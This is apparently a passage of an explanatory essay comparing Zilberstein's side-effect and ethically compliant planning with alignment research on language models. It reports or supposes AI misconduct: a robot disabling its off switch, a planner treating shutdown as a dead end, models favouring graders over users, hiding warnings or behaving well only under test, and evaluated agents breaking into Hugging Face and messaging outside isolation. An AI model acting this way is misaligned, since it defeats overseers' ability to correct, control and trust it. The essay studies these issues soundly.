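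The surveys asked hypothetical questions, and people may be less patient with a real robot. The side effects in the surveys fell on the users themselves, who would own the wet wall or sit in the bumpy car. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much harm to strangers a passenger would tolerate, and they don't measure what the strangers would accept.

### Harm that builds up

The 2020 method attaches each penalty to a single action, but some harms depend on what the agent did earlier. A user might forgive a car for one splash but not for splashing people all the way across town, and the car can't tell these cases apart if its states don't count past splashes. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), which Zilberstein co-wrote with Srivastava, Saisubramanian and others, presents a system that learns from whole trips labeled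 as having no, mild or severe side effects. It learns a finite state controller, which uses a few memory states to track the relevant history and predict the label. In a driving simulation, a controller with seven memory states learned from 300 trips and classified 89% of new ones correctly.

The planner then looks for the best policy within two limits, one on the loss to the task (the slack) and one on how often side effects occur. With the side-effect limit set to zero, it avoided all side effects in 10,000 simulated runs of the driving task. It did the same in box-pushing once the slack reached 20%, but found no acceptable plan at 15%.

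Srivastava and colleagues also exposed a flaw in the group's earlier planner. It divides the slack in advance, although the formula above implies that the slack applies to the trip as a whole. In each state, the planner keeps only actions whose expected task cost is within (1 − γ)δ of the lowest, where γ is the discount factor, which is slightly below one and makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.95, as in the 2022 experiments, a slack of three minutes allows only 0.15 minutes in each state. A car at the junction where the three routes divide therefore could not take the side streets, even though the whole trip would be within the limit.

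In one test, a robot could keep a rug clean by wrapping the box, which used up exactly the slack allowed. The earlier planner failed to do this even with a perfect model of the side effect. On a larger grid with 25% slack, it dirtied the rug in about 97% of runs, no better than a robot that had learned nothing. These tests used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the allowance in each state one-fifth of what it would be at 0.95. This may partly explain why the 2022 results looked so much better.

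### Harm that robots cause together

Robots acting together can also cause side effects that none of them would cause alone. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, including Zilberstein, describe robots that make too much noise when they push boxes at the same time and painting robots that block a corridor when more than one enters it. In their method, each robot learns its own task separately, then coordinates with its neighbours to reduce the shared penalty, using only actions that its slack permits.

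This removed about 60% of the side effects with six box-pushing robots and 90% in a larger setting with seven. But the seven robots used 36% of their slack on average, while the six used less than 3%. Robots that learned without coordinating used more slack in both cases and removed fewer side effects. In a follow-up without Zilberstein, *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) address the same problem by assigning blame for joint side effects to individual robots.

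### Should the task come first?

Zilberstein's strong semi-autonomous systems put staying in a live state ahead of efficiency, whereas the 2020 method puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects. These rankings are less inconsistent than they look, because dead ends and side effects are different problems. A dead end, such as a flat battery, would ruin the task, and the planner can rule it out before the machine sets off because the model already represents it. A side effect leaves the task intact and is missing from the model at first. The 2020 method is also meant only for harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, such as a dirty rug.

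In the 2021 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the method is "not suitable for safety-critical consequences", because it puts the task first. If every penalty in the route example were a thousand times larger, the main road would carry 10,000, the side streets 2,000 and the ring road still nothing. With three minutes of slack, the car would still take the side streets, accepting a penalty of 2,000 to avoid arriving four minutes later, because the method limits the delay but not the harm. If the penalty stood for danger to pedestrians' lives, the car should take the ring road.

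Learning from feedback is also too slow for such harms. People often discover a side effect only after it has happened, and the agent may then need hundreds of answers to learn the penalty. According to the survey, developers typically respond to safety-critical side effects by redesigning the model and evaluating it extensively before releasing the system again.

Reversing the order would make the car take the ring road even if that took three hours and the only harm it avoided was a few drops of water. To choose the right order, a designer has to know how severe the worst side effect could be and whom it would affect, but these are the effects that nobody thought to put in the model. A designer who puts the task first is therefore assuming that everything the model leaves out is tolerable. That assumption is safer for a vacuum cleaner than for a car, although a vacuum cleaner has caught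 a sleeping woman's hair.

The lexicographic model that Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced in 2015 lets a designer rank more than two objectives and use different rankings in different states. The side-effect papers use only a single ranking of two objectives. A car's designer could instead rank avoiding known dangers to life first, completing the journey second, and avoiding learned penalties for splashes third. If feedback showed that one of the lesser harms was dangerous, engineers could move it to the top, but they would then have to test the car again.

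Another option is to set limits on both harm and delay, as Srivastava and colleagues do. When no plan can meet both limits, their planner returns none, whereas the task-first planner would return a harmful one. Returning no plan is better if the machine can stay where it is, but a car already on a motorway would still need a safe way to stop.

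## How does this approach compare with alignment research centred on machine learning?

Zilberstein calls fully aligned AI a fantasy in Avi Blizovsky's *Prof. Shlomo Zilberstein* (2026), a Hebrew interview that the Israeli science site Hayadan published on 26 November. His example is the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*, who orders a broom to carry buckets of water and can't stop it from flooding the house. He says a system that obeys faithfully will not necessarily give people what they want. He argues that because nobody can count on AI systems' goals exactly matching people's, people should plan for what happens when the systems fail.

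Researchers who worry about far more powerful systems use the same example. In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that the broom does its task too well rather than rebelling. The setting is too complex for anyone to specify everything the apprentice cares about.

Stuart Russell, Zilberstein's co-author in 1993, made a similar argument in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (October 2026). According to InternetUA's *Fully Aligning AI with Human Interests Is Impossible* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his remarks, Russell considers perfect alignment unattainable and regrets having introduced the term in 2014. He also rejects the idea that alignment is a one-off process after which people can leave a system to run unattended. He blames what he calls the standard model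 of AI, in which a person states a goal and the machine works out how to reach it. This is fine for a laboratory robot that can only drive to the lift and greet visitors, because people can foresee most of what it might do. A machine with many more options in the real world may follow its goal too literally, as when King Midas's wish turned even his dinner to gold.

Zilberstein's planners mostly keep the standard model, however. The 2020 method for side effects treats the stated task as correct and adds a second, lower-priority objective.

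### Penalties for change and penalties for what people mind

Machine-learning researchers have also tried to add a penalty for side effects, but some of them did it without asking people anything. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. In its simplest form the penalty is

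d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes ten states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all ten. After breaking the vase, it can reach only five, so the penalty is 0.5. Walking across the room incurs no penalty because the robot can walk back.

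Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead penalize changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which need not be goals that anybody holds. An agent that preserves this ability often leaves the vase alone too.

These penalties can protect things that nobody remembered to mention, which learning from feedback can't do until somebody complains. But they measure change rather than harm. A penalty based on reachability might be very small for splashing a pedestrian, who will dry off, but it would penalize a robot for tearing open a cardboard box that its owner was about to throw away. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's method would learn from people that the splash matters and the box doesn't. Both kinds of penalty also need a description of the world that includes the thing at risk.

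Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues took a position between the two in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They work in symbolic planning, which describes the world in explicit logical facts, and define side effects by how the agent's actions affect other agents' ability to act. A robot that locks the kitchen door behind it causes a harmful side effect if somebody else needs to cook. The planner can penalise this without asking everyone about their preferences, though it needs some account of what others may want to do. It would probably miss the splash unless "arrive dry" were among the goals it considered, because the pedestrian can still walk to work in wet clothes.

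### How far should a machine trust its instructions?

Another approach makes the agent uncertain about its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a car only on dry roads and rewards it for speed. The reward then contains no information about puddles, so a cautious car would avoid them or slow down without being told to. To do this, it would need some way to detect that puddles were new.

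Doubt also affects whether a machine will let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person would allow good actions and stop bad ones, waiting for them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the robot should leave the switch working. A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 points has nothing to learn from the person. If it expects them to press the switch by mistake one time in ten, it expects 9 points from waiting and 10 from disabling the switch.

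This is awkward for Zilberstein's strong semi-autonomous systems, which may override a human action that leads to a dead end. Permanently switching a machine off stops it from reaching its goal, so a planner could classify shutdown as a dead end and try to prevent it. Designers can avoid this by treating shutdown as an acceptable outcome, but they have to remember to do it. Competence-aware systems are closer to Russell's idea because they treat a person's refusals as information. But they use that information to learn how far people trust them with an action, and the task stays fixed.

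### Knowing what people want and not doing it

When Zilberstein's car learns a penalty for splashing, the penalty goes into the quantity that the planner minimizes. If the estimate is right and the slack is large enough, the car stops splashing people. An engineer can also look up the penalty for driving through a puddle, change it and run the planner again. Information about what people want therefore reliably changes what the machine does, but only for things the model contains.

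A large language model has no such entry to edit. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters so that the model's outputs score better, and the resulting behaviour may serve a different goal from the one its developers intended. The most serious objection to applying Zilberstein's diagnosis to these systems seems to be that a model that has learned to please whoever grades it may have excellent information about what its users want and still not act on it.

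Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Each version had been taught both sets of wishes, so ignorance of them can't explain the shift. The experiment shows that more training can make this problem worse, though it doesn't show how a model with the usual safety training would behave.

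One could still say, in Zilberstein's terms, that a grader rewarding the appearance of good work has an incomplete objective, much like a car whose objective includes only travel time. A better grader would help, but even one that was perfect on the training tasks would not determine what goal the model had learned. A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score would behave identically wherever the two goals coincide, but differently later, when the grader was absent or easy to fool. The car doesn't have this second problem, because its designers write the objective into the planner directly.

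### Does testing catch the worst failures?

The two fields also differ in which harms they study. Saisubramanian and colleagues concentrate on frequent, moderate ones, such as dirty rugs, and their 2022 paper assumes that testing generally catches catastrophic failures before deployment. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's views that Soares co-wrote, argues that if people built superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome would be human extinction. A system could not learn a penalty from feedback on that outcome, because nobody would be left to give it.

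The assumption about testing is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner or a car, since a car with bad brakes will also stop badly on a test track. Some evidence from language models also supports the assumption. The Information reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

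Other events of 2026 count against it. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The test revealed a dangerous behaviour, but the agents harmed an outside company during it. Deception is a further difficulty, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for brakes.

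Russell's policy proposal also depends partly on tests. InternetUA reports that he wants governments to certify models before they reach the market, as they certify passenger aircraft. Certification would stop companies from releasing models that fail, but it wouldn't make the tests better at finding deception unless the requirement led companies to improve them.

### Can fallbacks make up for bad goals?

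The best defence of Zilberstein's approach is that much of it doesn't require the machine's goals to be perfect. If a car pulls over when its driver fails to respond, the passengers are safer whatever is wrong with its route planning. A competence-aware robot needs a person's permission before it can act alone at a new kind of door. These methods fit his advice in the interview to plan for failure. However, he and his co-authors developed them for robots and cars, so extending them to language models is an inference.

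Something similar is possible for an AI agent that works on a computer. Its operators could let it read files freely, require approval before it sends anything outside the company, and give it no access to payment systems. An agent that optimised only for its score still could not make a payment, provided the restriction held.

The reply is weaker where a fallback relies on the system's own report of its state. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 jobs are dangerous. If an honest but imperfect warning system misses one in ten of those, people won't hear about two of them. But if training has taught the agent that warnings lower its score, it may conceal all 20, and its supervisors will see a record with no warnings. A competence-aware system that learned from those supervisors' approvals would then grant the agent more autonomy.

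Handing over control has the same weakness, because a person can't take over in time if the agent reports that everything is fine. A partial solution is to take the evidence from somewhere the agent can't alter, such as a separate sensor on a robot or a log the agent has no permission to edit. The lunar rover described earlier separates safety from planning in a similar way.

The limits also have to withstand an agent that looks for ways around them. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in the OpenAI evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The 2021 survey excludes deliberate attacks from its definition of side effects, which makes sense for a case like the car and the puddle. But an agent searching for a gap in its restrictions poses much the same problem for its operators as an outside attacker. Zilberstein has since worked on attacks too, as a co-author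 of *Terrarium* (Nakamura et al., 2025), a testbed for studying safety, privacy and security when several language-model agents work together, including cases where some are malicious.

### Writing moral rules into a planner

Some of Zilberstein's other work addresses values more directly. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), which UMass Amherst lists as a Distinguished Paper at the AAAI conference, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein keep the task separate from the moral rules that limit it. The planner looks for the policy π that solves

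maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π) = true

where V is the value of the policy for the task and ρ is a moral principle that every policy either satisfies or violates. They give three ways of writing ρ, each a simplified version of an ethical theory. Under divine command theory, the designer lists forbidden states. Under prima facie duties, neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance. Under virtue ethics, the agent has to act as moral exemplars have acted.

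Unlike the slack method, which limits the delay, this method limits the harm. The three routes in the slack example last 20, 22 and 26 minutes and carry penalties of 10, 2 and 0 for splashing. If the car has a duty not to splash people and a tolerance of 2, it takes the 22-minute route. If the tolerance is zero, it takes the 26-minute route.

The authors tested the approach in driving simulations and in a user study with planning and robotics experts. Because the principle is explicit, a regulator or critic can read it and object to it, which is much harder with values a language model has learned in training. But the designer must know about a harm to forbid it, and must also choose the theory and the tolerance. A sequel, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), adds the idea of a moral community, the philosophical term for those whose interests count morally. This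 matters for the pedestrian at the puddle, whom a car built only around its passenger's wishes would ignore.

### Working with language models

Zilberstein's group has also started to use language models as components of larger systems. In *MAPLE*, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) describe a method for learning a person's preferences from both ordinary language and simple choices. A user might ask for a safe, scenic drive with no hurry. A language model turns the request into weights on named concepts such as safety, speed and scenery, and a route's score is the weighted sum of how well it does on each. The system then shows the user pairs of routes, and the user picks the better one in each pair.

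It combines the two sources with Bayes' rule:

P(ω | choices, language) ∝ P(choices | ω) × P(ω | language)

Here ω is a set of weights. The language model supplies the last term, and a standard formula for noisy choices supplies the one before it. Suppose the language model infers from the request a 70% chance that the user puts safety first and a 30% chance that they put speed first. The user then picks the faster of two routes, which a speed-first user would do 73% of the time and a safety-first user 27% of the time. After this one choice, the chance that the user puts safety first falls to about 46%, so speed is now the more likely priority. The user can read the new weights and object to them.

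On a simulated household task, Mahmud and colleagues compared five language models with B-REX, an earlier method that learns only from choices. The table gives the results after five rounds of feedback. The extra cost is how much worse the resulting plan was than the best plan, judged by the user's true preferences.

| Method | Preferences predicted correctly | Extra cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
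| B-REX, no language | 82% | 1.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 3.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.55 |

Four of the five models beat B-REX on both measures. GPT-4o-mini predicted preferences slightly better than B-REX but led to much worse plans, because its weights for some instructions were badly wrong. Good average predictions therefore don't guarantee good behaviour, even when no part of the system is optimising for a grader's approval.

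The method can also use a language model to avoid questions that the user would find too hard. In a route-planning test on OpenStreetMap data, this raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%. All the users were simulated. The method starts from a fixed list of concepts, and Mahmud and colleagues leave requests that fall outside the list to other work. If the list omits splashing pedestrians, for example, the method cannot account for a user's wish to avoid it.

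Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, deal with models that users can reach only through a company's interface, so that retraining is impossible. Users can still change the prompt (the instructions they send), or request several answers and keep the one that scores highest or wins a majority vote. People usually choose the prompt first and the number of answers later, and the paper gives an example of why this goes wrong:

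| | First question | Second question | Average, one answer | Average, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 63% |
| Prompt 2 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 77% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single answer is correct. Voting helps when that chance is above one half and hurts when it is below, so Prompt 1 is better with one answer and worse with ten. Mahmud and colleagues therefore choose the prompt and the number of answers together, based on how the user weighs the objectives and how much computing they will pay for. This resembles Zilberstein's early question of when more thinking stops being worthwhile. Across six tasks, two of them synthetic, their approach did up to 25% better than choosing the two separately and up to 50% better than choosing only the prompt.

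This work uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. On tasks such as balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, separate reward models scored the answers, and the method searches for answers with high scores. If a reward model overrates answers that merely look helpful, generating 32 answers instead of one gives the system more chances to find such an answer.
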